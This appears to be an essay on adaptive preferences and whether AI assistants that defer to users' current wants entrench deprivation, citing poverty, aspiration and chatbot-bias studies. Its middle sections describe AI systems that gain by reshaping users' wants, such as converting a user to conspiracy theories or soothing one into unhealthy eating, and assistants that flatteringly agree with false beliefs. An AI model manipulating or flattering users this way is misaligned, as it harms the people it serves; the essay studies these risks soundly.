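*W* is the satisfaction of person *i* in year *t*. α is a constant for each person, so the model compares people only with themselves and a naturally gloomy person doesn't distort the result. γ captures what was particular to each year, *C* covers circumstances such as age, marriage and employment, and ε is what remains unexplained. *D* equals one if the person is now poor and became poor *k* years ago. If people adapt, θ should start negative and shrink towards zero as *k* grows.

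People's satisfaction fell when they became poor and did not recover much as they stayed poor. Across 8,115 spells of poverty, people were about 0.23 points less satisfied in their first year of poverty than before it, 0.27 points less after four to five years, and 0.21 points less after more than five. For comparison, people who separated from a spouse were about 0.37 points less satisfied than when they were married.

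People who escape poverty early might differ from those who stay poor, so Clark and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the longer spells of poverty, and still found no recovery. Women were a partial exception. Their loss fell from 0.29 points in the first year to 0.13 after five years, while men's grew from 0.14 to 0.31. Women's recovery came from those who were 60 or older when they became poor, and it might reflect recovery from bereavement more than adjustment to poverty. Fewer than 300 of the roughly 4,600 spells among women lasted five years.

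Rafael Di Tella and colleagues found in the same German survey that people adapt completely to changes in income within four years, but Clark and colleagues reply that few of those changes were falls into poverty. Ten years of British panel data suggest that people get used to income gains more readily than to losses. People whose incomes had risen were no more satisfied with their finances than people whose incomes had stayed level, but people whose incomes had fallen were less satisfied. *Poverty profiles and well-being*, which covers 49,000 people in Germany, found that those who had once been poor reported lower satisfaction even when they were no longer poor, so poverty may have lasting effects.

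This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that people soon adapt to losing money, but much weaker evidence about the people Sen had in mind. Clark and colleagues had to exclude anyone who was already poor when first surveyed, because they couldn't date the start of that person's poverty. The people they kept had typically lost over 40% of their real income on becoming poor, so they could compare their situation with a better one they had known. A woman who has never had money of her own can't make that comparison. Even if the survey had included her, the constant α would have absorbed the effect of her lifelong low expectations. Satisfaction is also an imperfect measure of wants, since someone can be content and still want a great deal, or be dissatisfied without wanting anything in particular.

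Research on schooling comes closer to measuring wants. In LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns describes Tania Burchardt's analysis of a survey that follows people born in Britain in 1970. Among sixteen-year-olds who had the option of staying in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they took it. These teenagers apparently could have stayed and chose not to, as we would expect if deprivation had lowered their wants. But a teenager who wants as much as anyone else might still leave because his family needs another wage, or because nobody he knows has benefited from staying on. Robeyns concludes that adaptation is real, but she also cites a development studies review by David Clark, which found only "limited support" for it in the evidence.

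### What people do when examples or options change

It is hard to tell from a survey why deprived people aim lower, even when it shows that they do. Field experiments can help a little more with explaining why, because researchers change something in people's lives and then observe what those people seek.

Bernard, Dercon and colleagues (2014), in *The Future in Mind*, wanted to know why poor farmers in rural Ethiopia often pass up investments with high returns. They invited randomly chosen people to watch documentaries about people from similar communities who had succeeded in farming or business without help from the government or charities. A placebo group watched an Ethiopian entertainment programme, in case the outing alone raised people's spirits, and a control group only answered the survey. Six months later, aspirations had risen among those who saw the documentaries but not in the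 other two groups. The documentaries also affected people's savings and their spending on children's schooling.

The films may have raised people's aspirations without making them want more. In slides from 2019, Bernard and colleagues define aspirations as beliefs about what outcomes are possible in a person's future. On that definition, if a farmer has always wanted to send his daughter to secondary school and learns from a film that a man like him managed it, his aspirations rise but his wants stay the same. If pessimism was holding him back, the film gave him the kind of evidence he needed. For the 2026 version of *The Future in Mind*, the researchers returned to the households five years after the screening. A follow-up that long can distinguish brief enthusiasm from a lasting change in how people plan, but even a lasting rise in investment would not show whether people wanted more or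 only believed more was possible.

An Indian law created a natural experiment by reserving the leadership of randomly selected village councils for women from 1993. Beaman, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Female Leadership Raises Aspirations and Educational Attainment for Girls*, used 8,453 surveys of adolescents aged 11 to 15 and their parents in 495 villages. Parents had lower aspirations for girls than for boys, and girls had lower aspirations for themselves than boys did. Where a woman had led the council for two election cycles, the gender gap in aspirations was 25% smaller among parents and 32% smaller among adolescents than in villages that had never had a reserved seat.

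Behaviour changed as well. J-PAL, a research centre that runs and summarizes randomized trials, reports that under councils without reserved seats, boys were 6% more likely than girls to attend school, and girls did 79 minutes more housework a day than boys. After two cycles of female leadership, the schooling gap disappeared and the housework gap shrank by 18 minutes.

This is better evidence of a change in wants than the Ethiopian films provide. Beaman and colleagues found no sign that young women's job opportunities had improved, so they attribute the effect mainly to the women leaders as role models. If girls' aspirations had depended only on the jobs available, they should not have risen. Still, a girl who sees a woman run the council learns that women can do the job, and her parents learn that a girl might need an education. Changed beliefs could therefore explain much of the effect.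 About two-thirds of the gap among adolescents remained, which may partly reflect adaptation and partly a sound estimate of what happens to girls in those villages.

*On Her Own Account* (2021) reports an experiment in which Erica Field and colleagues directly changed women's options. A public works programme in India usually paid a woman's wages into an account held by the male head of her household. The researchers gave rural women their own bank accounts and randomly varied whether the wages went there. In some villages they also trained women to use the accounts. Women who received both the deposits and the training later did more paid work, both in the programme and in private jobs, than women who received only an account.

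Many of these women probably already had some wish to earn, but didn't think it worth working for money that somebody else would control. An assistant that judged only by their staying at home would have concluded that they preferred not to work. In the longer run, though, the women who had the deposits and training also became more accepting of women's work, and their husbands saw less social disadvantage in having a wife who worked. These effects were concentrated in households where women had worked least and norms against it were strongest. Constraint seems to explain the early change in behaviour, while the later change looks more like a change in values.

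### Making the best of bad options

The philosopher H. E. Baber thinks constraint explains nearly all the famous cases. In *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (2017), she argues that writers on adaptive preferences have confused preferring something with desiring it. She thinks they use "desire" to mean a felt craving that causes frustration when it goes unmet. A preference is a disposition to choose one thing over another, given the relevant information, and a person can have it without feeling anything. Baber gives the example of her own dieting. She no longer craves bread and cheese, but her preference for them hasn't changed, because she would still eat them if they didn't make her gain weight.

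She applies the same reasoning to Jayamma, whose ranking she takes to be:

1. a better job, with no frustration
2. her present job, with no frustration
3. her present job, with frustration

Jayamma can't get the first, so she does well to settle for the second. She looks at what happens to other women in her position, concludes that protest would probably fail, and doesn't waste energy on anger. Nussbaum thought Jayamma had no sense of being wronged. Baber calls that speculation and says Nussbaum never discussed rights with Jayamma.

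On this account, Vasanti preferred a home without beatings to one with occasional beatings, and preferred either to living on the street. She stayed with her husband because she thought the street was the alternative. She had good reason to think so, since custom was against her family taking her back. But she left once she knew they would, and they did take her back. Baber likewise explains the women near Mahabubnagar as people who learned that they could have better conditions.

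Baber allows that preferences sometimes change. In 1973, bank robbers in Stockholm held several employees hostage in a vault. Some of the hostages became attached to their captors, and one of them, Kristin Ehnmark, begged the Swedish prime minister by telephone to let her leave with them. She later said that a person's values and morals somehow change in such a situation. The hostages were not eager to escape when they had the chance, whereas the women in Nussbaum's stories took better options once they believed those options were available. Baber infers that the women had preferred those options all along.

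That inference is open to question, because people can form a want at the moment someone offers them something and reach for it just as readily as people who had wanted it for years. Baber avoids this problem partly by defining a preference as whatever a person would choose given all the relevant information. On this definition, anyone who chooses clean water after learning about it already preferred it, whatever went on in her mind beforehand. The definition is reasonable, but it means the claim that preferences didn't change follows partly from the definition rather than from evidence. Baber also accepts that people may hold back from a good offer because they doubt it is real, so a refusal is not clear evidence of adaptation either.

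Baber's account is hardest to defend where people endorse their own subordination. She cites a global survey in which at least a third of women in 19 countries agreed that a husband can be justified in beating his wife. In Rwanda, 96% of women agreed. Baber suggests that many of them were reporting what local norms permit rather than what they themselves valued, since people who have never encountered other norms may not distinguish the two. She notes that women's acceptance of wife-beating fell from 44% to 21% in Nigeria between 2003 and 2013, and from 39% to 10% in Benin over a similar period. She attributes such differences to information, because secondary or higher education and household wealth are the most consistent predictors of rejecting the practice.

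But education also shapes what people value, and the survey can't separate this effect from that of giving them information. If a woman learns that other people think wife-beating is wrong and then comes to think so herself, her values seem to have changed too. Baber is most persuasive about Vasanti and Jayamma, where the better option is plain and the obstacle is outside the woman, but less so about cases where the woman would need to think differently about what she is owed.

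### What an AI could learn if Baber is right

If Baber is right about even half the cases, an AI could do much better without correcting anyone. The trouble would lie in how it infers preferences from choices. Write *a* for work at the men's rate, *b* for the kiln worker's present job and *c* for no job. Suppose she ranks them

$$a \succ b \succ c$$

but only *b* and *c* are open to her. She chooses *b*, and so would a woman who really did prefer the present job to the better-paid one, so more choices between *b* and *c* cannot tell the two women apart.

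If a system is given the wrong set of options, its estimate of what she wants would get worse as it gathers data. Suppose its designers assume that *a* is available, perhaps because the law requires equal pay. Each month she stays in her job, the system would record her as turning down the better wage and assign a higher probability to her not wanting it. With the correct set of options, it would infer only that she prefers her job to having none.

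An assistant could ask her whether she would take the men's rate if she were sure of keeping her job. If she says yes, it can act on her answer and still be purely personalized. It might keep finding her cheap rice and also tell her when another kiln is hiring on better terms. In Vasanti's case, the most useful thing an assistant could have done was help her find out whether her family would take her in.

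Jayamma ranks her present job without frustration second and the same job with frustration third. An assistant that made her angry about her pay without offering anything better would therefore leave her worse off by her own ranking. Baber strongly objects to consciousness-raising, which she finds patronizing, and thinks poor women need money and public services. An assistant can supply neither, but it can treat a person's calm as a sensible response to her situation and still look for ways to improve that situation.

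Asking people what they want can't reveal everything that Baber's definition counts, because it includes what they would choose with all the relevant information, even about possibilities that have never occurred to them. A woman who has never heard of a health visitor can't say that she prefers to have one. If the assistant tells her about health visitors and she then asks for one, it is still following her stated wants, but if it decides on her behalf that she would want one, it is relying on a prediction instead.

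### Sorting the evidence

The studies sort roughly as follows, though several fit more than one explanation.

| Evidence | What researchers observed | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Singur; Kerala and Bihar | Deprived people reported less illness | Different beliefs about health; wants not measured |
| Clark and colleagues | Satisfaction stayed low during poverty | Mostly unchanged wants under constraint, if satisfaction is any guide |
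| Burchardt's sixteen-year-olds | Past deprivation influenced who stayed in education | Changed wants, or constraints the data missed |
| Bernard and colleagues | Films raised aspirations | Changed beliefs about what is possible |
| Beaman and colleagues | Women leaders narrowed the gap in aspirations | Changed beliefs, and probably some changed wants |
| Field and colleagues | Women worked more, and later approved more of women working | Unchanged wants under constraint at first, then changed values |
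| Vasanti and Jayamma, as Baber reads them | Vasanti left when she could; Jayamma did not protest | Unchanged wants under constraint |

No case in the table clearly shows deprivation removing a want. Showing that would require a record of what people wanted before they were deprived, or evidence that they turned down an option they understood, believed in and could afford. The teenagers Burchardt studied come closest to providing the second kind of evidence. There is much better evidence that deprivation changes people's beliefs and constrains their choices, and these two effects together could explain most of what philosophers have attributed to adaptation.

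Deprivation still clearly lowers what people choose and ask for, which is enough to raise the dilemma. Jayamma asked for nothing she thought she couldn't get, whether or not she would have eagerly taken a better job. If Baber is right, an AI that relies on unprompted requests will still fail her, but it could correct much of that by asking better questions and supplying facts. The AI would need a standard other than people's own wants only for those whose wants have changed so deeply that they would turn down the better option even when they understood it and could have it. The evidence suggests that such people exist, but that there are probably fewer of them than the literature on adaptive preferences implies.

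## How an AI that defers to current wants can entrench them

The kiln worker was underpaid and asked for little before she used the assistant. If both are still true a year later, the assistant may have failed to help her but not entrenched anything, since the same might have happened without it. So step 3 of the dilemma needs a mechanism by which serving a person's current wants sustains those wants or her poverty.

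The most likely mechanism is a feedback loop. A person chooses from the few options she has, or thinks she has, and the assistant treats her choices as her tastes and suggests things that match. She then rarely comes across anything that might change her mind, so her next choices look like her last ones, and the system's confidence in its estimate of her tastes grows.

### The job she stops hearing about

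Suppose a woman is choosing between two jobs. Job A pays 1 for certain. Job B pays 2 if it works out and nothing if it doesn't. It works out for 60% of people like her, but she believes the figure is 10%. She therefore expects B to pay 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 on average, so she picks A.

The system knows the true odds, by which B is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and it assumes that she knows them too. On that assumption her choice makes sense only if something about B puts her off. If *d* is the size of her dislike, then

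$$1.2 - d \le 1, \quad\text{so}\quad d \ge 0.2$$

The system infers that she dislikes B by at least 0.2 and stops showing her jobs like it. But she doesn't dislike B. She wants more money and is wrong about how to get it, and she would choose A as long as she believed that B works out less than half the time.

Without the assistant, she might have learned that B was the better bet. Suppose she holds her belief about as firmly as if she had watched ten people try B and seen one succeed. If 60% of the people she then heard about did well, she would need to hear about more than forty of them before B looked better. That could take years of gossip. If an assistant becomes her main source of news about work and leaves B out, her estimate stays at 10%. The assistant could instead tell her the odds. If she believed it, she would compare B's expected payoff of 1.2 with the alternative's 1 and take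 B.

A second woman knows the odds, but after years of going without, she no longer values the extra pay, so earning 2 is worth no more to her than earning 1. For her, B is worth 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, and she picks A. Telling her the odds would not change her choice. The system is right that she prefers A, and if it goes by her current wants, it has no reason to bring up B again.

Both women pick A every time until someone tells them the odds, and then only the first one switches. Telling people the odds can therefore show whether their choice depended on not knowing them, as well as help those whose choice did.

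The first woman could also come to resemble the second. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) notes, in a review of the psychology of choice, that people often come to value what they chose more and what they rejected less. If the first woman spends enough years in A because she is mistaken about the odds, she may no longer care about the correct odds by the time she learns them.

### A model in which the AI changes what people want

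The job example assumes each woman's wants stay fixed while the assistant learns them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* drops that assumption. It starts from the Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent acting over time. At each step, the AI takes an action, the state of the world changes, and a single reward function scores the step. The AI looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns the highest expected total reward over a horizon of *H* steps.

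The paper's version, the *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, has these parts:

$$M=\langle S,\ \Theta,\ A,\ T,\ \{R_\theta\}\rangle, \qquad T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

*S* is the set of possible states of the world, and *A* is the set of actions the AI can take. Each θ in Θ is a possible "cognitive state" of the person, which includes her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she evaluates what happens. Each cognitive state has its own reward function *R*. The transition rule *T* gives the probability of the next world state and cognitive state, given the current ones and the AI's action. A single action can therefore change both her circumstances and how she judges them.

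The paper calls a problem *normatively ambiguous* when no single policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have. In its example, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob currently scores each exposure at −100, but he would score it at +100 if he became a conspiracy theorist. The unconverted Bob wants the AI never to show him such material, even if he converts, while the converted Bob wants the AI always to show it.

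In the model, an AI influences Bob if his cognitive state evolves differently under the AI's policy than it would under an AI that did nothing. By this definition, entrenching a preference is influence, because it keeps someone's wants the same when they would otherwise have changed. But an AI can entrench a woman's deprivation without influencing her, if it makes her less likely to find better work but doesn't affect her wants.

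### Eight objectives for a person whose wants can change

The paper compares eight objectives, which differ in which of a person's reward functions they use to evaluate the AI's actions. The second woman from the job example can serve as a test case. Suppose a month in B would revive her taste for the extra pay, and she would then keep it. For simplicity, each month in B is counted at its average value, which is 0.6 by her present wants and 1.2 by her revived ones. A month in A is worth 1 by either. If the AI does nothing, she stays in A, but it can also talk her into trying B. The table shows what each objective would choose for her and the main faults the paper finds in it.

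| Objective | How it judges each month | Choice for her | Main faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial wants | By the wants she started with | A | Locks those wants in, and can leave her miserable later |
| Current wants | By the wants she has that month | B, if it plans more than three months ahead | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to satisfy |
| Final wants | By the wants she ends up with | B | Gives the AI a free hand to influence her |
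| Natural shifts | By the wants she would have had without the AI | A | Gives up on helping her change for the better, and can still influence her badly |
| Constrained current wants | By current wants, but the AI may not alter how they develop | A | Often allows little except doing nothing |
| Myopic | By current wants, one month at a time | A | Makes the AI less capable, and can still influence her badly |
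| Privileged wants | By one set of wants that the designer thinks correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to pick the set |
| Unambiguous improvement | Allows only policies at least as good as doing nothing by every set of wants she could have | A | May rule out everything except doing nothing |

The initial-wants objective resembles training an assistant on a reward model fitted to the user at the start. The paper describes a hypothetical therapy chatbot trained this way for a user called Charlie. If Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when the system learns his preferences, it will encourage those patterns, even if he was bound to question them later. The paper calls this *reward lock-in*. Relearning his preferences periodically wouldn't necessarily help, because a person whose wants the system has locked in may express the same wants again.

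Serving someone's initial wants can also change those wants. Derek, a character the paper adapts from Parfit, has a great ambition to be a poet. An AI that serves this ambition will motivate him to become one, and he will then find that he hates it. His original wants still imply that the AI should keep him working as a poet.

An AI that serves current wants can gain by changing them, even though it looks safer because it listens to people as they change. With Bob it loses 100 on the first exposure, breaks even on the second and comes out ahead from the third, so it converts him if it plans at least three steps ahead. It has the same incentive to move the second woman into B. Over *H* months, staying in A earns *H*, while trying B earns 0.6 in the first month and 1.2 in each later month, which is more than *H* whenever *H* is above three. More generally, the paper proves that in a simple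 class of cases, an AI with a long enough horizon will always choose to influence a person if her average reward after the influence is higher than the best available without it.

Here the AI revives a want that deprivation had removed, but the same incentive can also lead it to remove one. If job B disappears, a woman who still longs for it may be so frustrated that a month in A is worth only 0.5 to her. If the AI can talk her out of wanting B, the same month is worth 1, so the AI scores higher by creating an adaptive preference where there wasn't one. In the paper's milder example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant learns in training that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging does, so it lets her eat badly, and she ends up truly satisfied.

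Shortening the AI's planning horizon doesn't remove the problem. An AI that never looks ahead has no incentive to change people's wants gradually, but it also can't detect harm that builds up slowly. In the paper's clickbait example, a recommender that considers only the next click always chooses clickbait, even though users gradually lose trust in the recommender.

Five of the eight objectives leave the second woman in A, and most of those five were designed to discourage the AI from meddling with people's wants. The objectives that would move her into B without anyone first deciding which wants are correct would also turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. We can't tell from the numbers which result is right, because the same numbers fit a story in which a woman enjoys a modest job and an assistant talks her into caring about money. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*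 notes that in its own cases, too, attaching a new story to the same mathematics can make bad influence look good.

These results are all theoretical. The examples use invented numbers and assume that the AI already knows how its actions affect a person's wants. They prove that sensible-looking objectives can entrench wants, but not that any deployed assistant does so.

### What Claude's users approve of

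In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a related problem in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. Because a person's values are seldom clear from transcripts, the researchers mainly had a language model rate each conversation's potential to lead the user in one of those directions.

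Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, conversations that could seriously distort the user's beliefs, made up 0.076% of the total. Moderate or severe potential for some kind of harm appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. There were also signs of actual harm. Users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, since people who regret taking advice don't always go back to tell the assistant.

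The users' ratings matter more for entrenchment. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average. So did conversations in which users had actually come to believe something false. Ratings were well below average when users had acted or judged against their own values, apparently because many of these users said they regretted it.

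People seem to rate an assistant lower for harm they have noticed, and someone with an adaptive preference typically hasn't noticed any. The kiln worker would presumably give a thumbs up to good advice about rice. A developer who trained on such ratings would reward the assistant for leaving her as she is. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model (also called a reward model) on 360 artificial prompts written to invite disempowering replies. When they picked the replies it scored highest, the share of disempowering ones hardly changed, so training on that model would apparently neither create the problem nor fix it.

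The study could not have found the kind of entrenchment described in step 3, however common it is. By its definition, even a prisoner can be empowered if she understands her situation and acts on her own values, regardless of whether deprivation shaped those values. An assistant that gave Jayamma accurate advice on living with an unequal wage, without pressuring her, would get a perfect score. The study also examined conversations one at a time, so it couldn't show whether anyone's wants stayed the same for months.

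The study does make it plausible that an assistant could entrench beliefs. When Claude risked distorting someone's view of reality, it most often did so by agreeing with what the user already thought, and outright fabrication was rare. If the first woman in the job example said that people like her never get jobs like B, an assistant with this habit might well agree.

### Choices that change within two weeks

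The loop also depends on the system treating a few choices as a lasting taste. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues tested how stable people's choices are in *Moral Change or Noise?*, a study presented at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2026. They showed people pairs of imaginary patients and asked which should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight respects, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six of these came up twice in every session, with the order shuffled so that people wouldn't recognize them.

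The researchers analysed 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. On average, people changed their answer to the same question around 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved harder trade-offs. The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the more the two models differed. For people whose answers and models were both unstable, the error rate in predicting their choices was 5–16% higher than for stable people.

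Some participants seemed to simplify their reasoning over time, using fewer of the eight facts. Others seemed inconsistent, perhaps because they were tired or distracted. Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI should follow the earlier preference, the later one or something else, and think the answer depends on whether the person has really changed her mind.

This finding shows how the loop could start from a single refusal. Suppose a woman would take job B on four days out of five, and the assistant stops suggesting any kind of job that she turns down once. There is a one in five chance that it drops B after the first suggestion, even though she would probably have accepted B the following week. The finding is not evidence of entrenchment, because no AI was responding to the participants' choices and nothing suggests that they were deprived.

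### Advice that depends on who is asking

An assistant often has no record of someone's choices and has to guess what she wants. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, tested what chatbots guess when two users differ only in sex, using 86,000 requests for advice on negotiating a job offer. In the first experiment, the candidates stated their gender, and the chatbots advised men to ask for $2,408 more than women on average. In the second, only names and pronouns revealed the candidate's sex, and all four models recommended higher salaries for men. The gap ranged from $1,594 for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to $15,915 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

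The models also recommended different priorities to women and men. In the first experiment, 80% of mentions of childcare support came in advice to women. In the second, the models ranked 25 terms of employment by importance. The odds that they ranked remote work higher were 2.3 times as great for women as for men, and the ratio for parental leave was almost the same. They ranked company shares, relocation help and pay rises higher for men. No prompt had mentioned children or the candidate's preferences. The differences closely matched the views of 500 American adults about which terms suit a breadwinner or a caregiver.

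People who have had less may get even lower figures. Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, asked four models what salary to request for jobs in Denver, varying the applicant's sex, ethnicity and migrant status. Of 400 comparisons between groups, 111 showed a significant difference, and refugees mostly got lower figures than expatriates. When the researchers combined the traits with the highest and lowest average suggestions, a "Male Asian expatriate" got significantly higher figures than a "Female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 tests. Few users would mention all these traits in one request, but an assistant with a memory can collect them over many conversations. The models in that study are now old, but Born and colleagues still found a gap between the sexes in newer ones. They didn't test migrant status.

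These chatbots relied on what they associated with the user's group, not on the user's current wants, because the users hadn't expressed any. Any personalized assistant also starts without knowing what a new user wants, and one standard method is to give her a starting profile based on similar people. If deprivation has lowered the wants of many people like her, her profile will include those lowered wants before she has said anything.

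Born and colleagues argue that applying a group average to someone who has revealed nothing about herself is discrimination, even if the models are right about what women and men tend to want. They add that workplace norms and the expectation of caring for children shape those wants. They also cite research in which the difference between women's and men's stated preferences for family-friendly terms shrank once the long-term cost in pay was made clear. The women in that research resemble the first woman in the job example more than the second.

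The difference in salary advice could affect the deprivation itself. If an employer agreed to whatever the candidate asked for and then raised her pay by 3% a year, a starting gap of $2,408 would cost her about $27,600 over ten years, and she would never know what the chatbot tells men. Born and colleagues' study is good evidence that chatbots steer women and men towards different goals. But it didn't measure whether users follow the advice, so it shows only that an effect on women's pay is plausible.

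### What people can imagine for themselves

A person can't ask for something that never occurs to her. Fazelpour and Magnani (2025), in *Aspirational Affordances of AI*, analyse how stories, images and concepts affect which futures people can imagine for themselves. They borrow the term "affordance" from psychology, where it means an action that the surroundings make possible for a particular person. Stairs, for example, offer a way up to someone who can walk, but not to someone in a wheelchair. An *aspirational affordance* is a possibility that a culture's stories and images offer someone imagining her own future. If she has often seen people like herself doing a job, doing it herself comes to mind easily and seems more likely.

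On their account, an AI causes *aspirational harm* when its output distorts or depletes these materials so that people can't imagine possibilities that matter to them. They think AI deserves more scrutiny than books or films. A chatbot's replies are personal and persuasive, and people read them in private, where nobody else can object. A few companies also control the systems that produce a growing share of this material.

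This would explain how the loop could affect people who never turn anything down. An assistant that had learned the tastes of Lila Datania's viewers beforehand would have had no reason to show them her videos of poor women doing health work. Still, Fazelpour and Magnani propose a concept and do not measure the effect. They also insist that the effect depends on the person, since two people can see the same college advertisement and only one may have the money and support to take it seriously.

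None of these studies shows an AI making an adaptive preference last. Researchers could test this by giving one group an assistant that filters its suggestions by each person's past choices and another group an assistant that doesn't, then comparing what the two groups know and want a year later.

### What a deferring assistant also provides

The loop leaves out most of what assistants do for people. If the kiln worker asks, the assistant that finds her cheap rice can also read her payslip, explain the law on equal pay and tell her what other kilns offer. Assistants can also give advice on negotiating a salary, which used to require a coach or a well-informed friend. Despite their criticism, Born and colleagues think developers could use the same personalization to narrow the gaps they found. Sharma and colleagues expect AI to empower people greatly in many cases, and suggest an assistant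 that remembers a user's values might be less likely to lead her away from them. Tutoring systems and therapy chatbots are often meant to change the user.

Giving people what they already want can also change what they want later. In the Indian experiment with bank accounts, the women who got their own wages and some training became more accepting of women working, without anyone correcting their values first.

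In the job example, if the assistant says nothing, the first woman takes A and gets 1. If it tells her the odds, she takes B and gets 1.2 on average, by her own valuation. An assistant that aims only to satisfy her current wants therefore has good reason to tell her, whether or not she asks. Hiding B serves those wants badly, and a better system could tell her about it while remaining just as deferential.

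The second woman would take A whatever the assistant told her about the odds. The assistant would describe job B honestly if she asked, but her current wants give it no reason to bring it up. Whether its silence entrenches those wants depends on her other sources of information. If her cousin works in a job like B and talks about it every Sunday, the silence matters little. If she knows nobody who does such work, even a narrow assistant may tell her more about the world than she would otherwise hear. The worst case is a woman who used to hear about other lives from neighbours, notice boards and the radio, and now asks the assistant instead.

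## Whether wants can be corrected without an outside standard

An assistant that tells a woman her true odds in a better-paid job may change her choice without deciding what is good for her, because she already wanted more money. Step 4 of the dilemma implies that corrections like this are limited, because going further requires a view of her good that her wants don't supply. Philosophers have tried to go further in two ways. One is to replace a person's current wants with those she would have if she could think under better conditions. The other is to discount any wants she acquired in a bad way, regardless of what they are for.

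### What people would want if they knew more

The economist John Harsanyi gave an influential version of the first idea in an essay in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond*. He held that in judging what is good for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". When people want things that are bad for them, Harsanyi thought, this could only mean that what they want now conflicts with their own preferences at some deeper level. He therefore distinguished a person's *manifest preferences*, which are those his behaviour shows, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless logic or strong emotion, from his *true preferences*. These are the preferences he would have if he knew all the relevant facts, always reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice.

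Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, proposed a more ambitious version called *coherent extrapolated volition*. His *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* presents it as a goal for an extremely advanced AI whose designers are extremely confident that they can align it with complicated targets. The AI would do what people now alive would want it to do if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it does and consider all the arguments, knew themselves perfectly and had better self-control. It would do this only to the extent that most people, improved in these ways, would want the same things. An earlier formulation, in LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, also imagines that we "were more the people we wished we were, had grown up farther together".

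Yudkowsky's proposal is about humanity as a whole, and its requirement of agreement doesn't suit an assistant with one user. If the assistant gave the kiln worker whatever most people would want on reflection, its standard would no longer come from her. But a designer could drop the requirement of agreement and extrapolate each user's wants separately, which would come close to Harsanyi's true preferences.

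### What the facts would change for Vasanti and Jayamma

Idealization works well for Vasanti if Baber is right that she stayed because she thought the alternative was the street. She hated the violence but didn't know that her family would take her in. Nussbaum describes her as terrified about how she would survive if she left, but Harsanyi's definition sets aside preferences that rest on strong emotion. On this reading, her true preference was to leave, and an assistant could have concluded this without any theory of flourishing. But by Nussbaum's account, Vasanti also put up with abuse because she saw it as part of a woman's lot, and she lacked the idea that she had a right not to be beaten. An assistant could have told her what the law says, but it is less clear that "you deserve better than this" is the same sort of fact. If Baber is right, Vasanti didn't need to settle that question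 to leave.

Jayamma's case is harder. She already knew how the kiln paid women. If she was wrong about what would happen to a woman who protested, the right information might have changed what she did about her wages. But it is hard to find a missing fact behind her acceptance that her husband could spend his earnings on himself. She could learn that some couples pool their money, and it might not change her mind. More careful reasoning would expose a contradiction only if she already believed that couples ought to share, and by Nussbaum's account she didn't. She was also quite calm, so distress wasn't keeping her from thinking clearly.

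That leaves the state of mind most conducive to rational choice, which Harsanyi doesn't describe further. Nussbaum argues that Jayamma was plainly not in such a state, because she was so used to thinking of unequal control over money as normal for women. But a designer who accepts this has to count freedom from traditional hierarchy and a sense of one's own worth as parts of thinking clearly, and "true preferences" then means much more than preferences based on facts and logic.

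In a footnote, Nussbaum also offers a way to get further with Jayamma's own wants. The economist Gary Becker observed that women and minorities often invest too little in their own education because they grew up believing that they couldn't do what other people do. Nussbaum suggests that such a woman's general want for a flourishing life is not distorted, but that her specific want for little schooling is, because it rests on false beliefs about what would give her that life. Jayamma supported her children alone. If she wanted them to stay in school and her husband's wages would have paid for it, her want for the children counts against his keeping the money. An assistant could point this out using only her wants and some arithmetic. This wouldn't work if her acceptance frustrated none of her other wants, or if she had seen the conflict and still thought that a husband's money was his own.

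### Whether better thinking can be free of values

The philosopher Richard Brandt tried harder than Harsanyi to keep values out of the procedure. He called a desire rational if it would survive, or result from, a process he named *cognitive psychotherapy*, in which a person reflects clearly and repeatedly on the available facts, without influence from prestige, evaluative language, rewards or punishments. A patient AI assistant might come closer to providing this than any human therapist.

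Nussbaum replies that even these rules express values. Brandt excludes authority and intimidation because he cares about independence and liberty. She agrees that these are important, but not that the method is value-free. She finds the same problem in the mistakes he expects the therapy to remove, such as exaggerated desires that come from early deprivation. Brandt's example, from a letter to a newspaper advice column, is a man who grew up fatherless during the Depression and is now rich, but is so anxious to save for his old age that he buys second-hand clothes and eats stale bread. Deprivation inflated his want, whereas it seems to have done the reverse in Jayamma's case. Nussbaum asks how anyone can tell that a desire for money is exaggerated without a view of how much money matters.

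Brandt could answer that nobody has to judge this beforehand, because whatever the man still wants after reflecting on the facts is rational. That is consistent, but it means Brandt can't promise that the therapy will remove the wants he thinks it should. The man may go on eating stale bread, and Jayamma may go on accepting her husband's habits, because some wants are stubborn. The therapy might also remove wants that almost everyone would like to keep. Brandt regards some aversions, such as one to collecting garbage, as mistakes because people get them from their culture and not from experience. Nussbaum points out that a child may also need a culture to teach her to hate cruelty or to care about justice.

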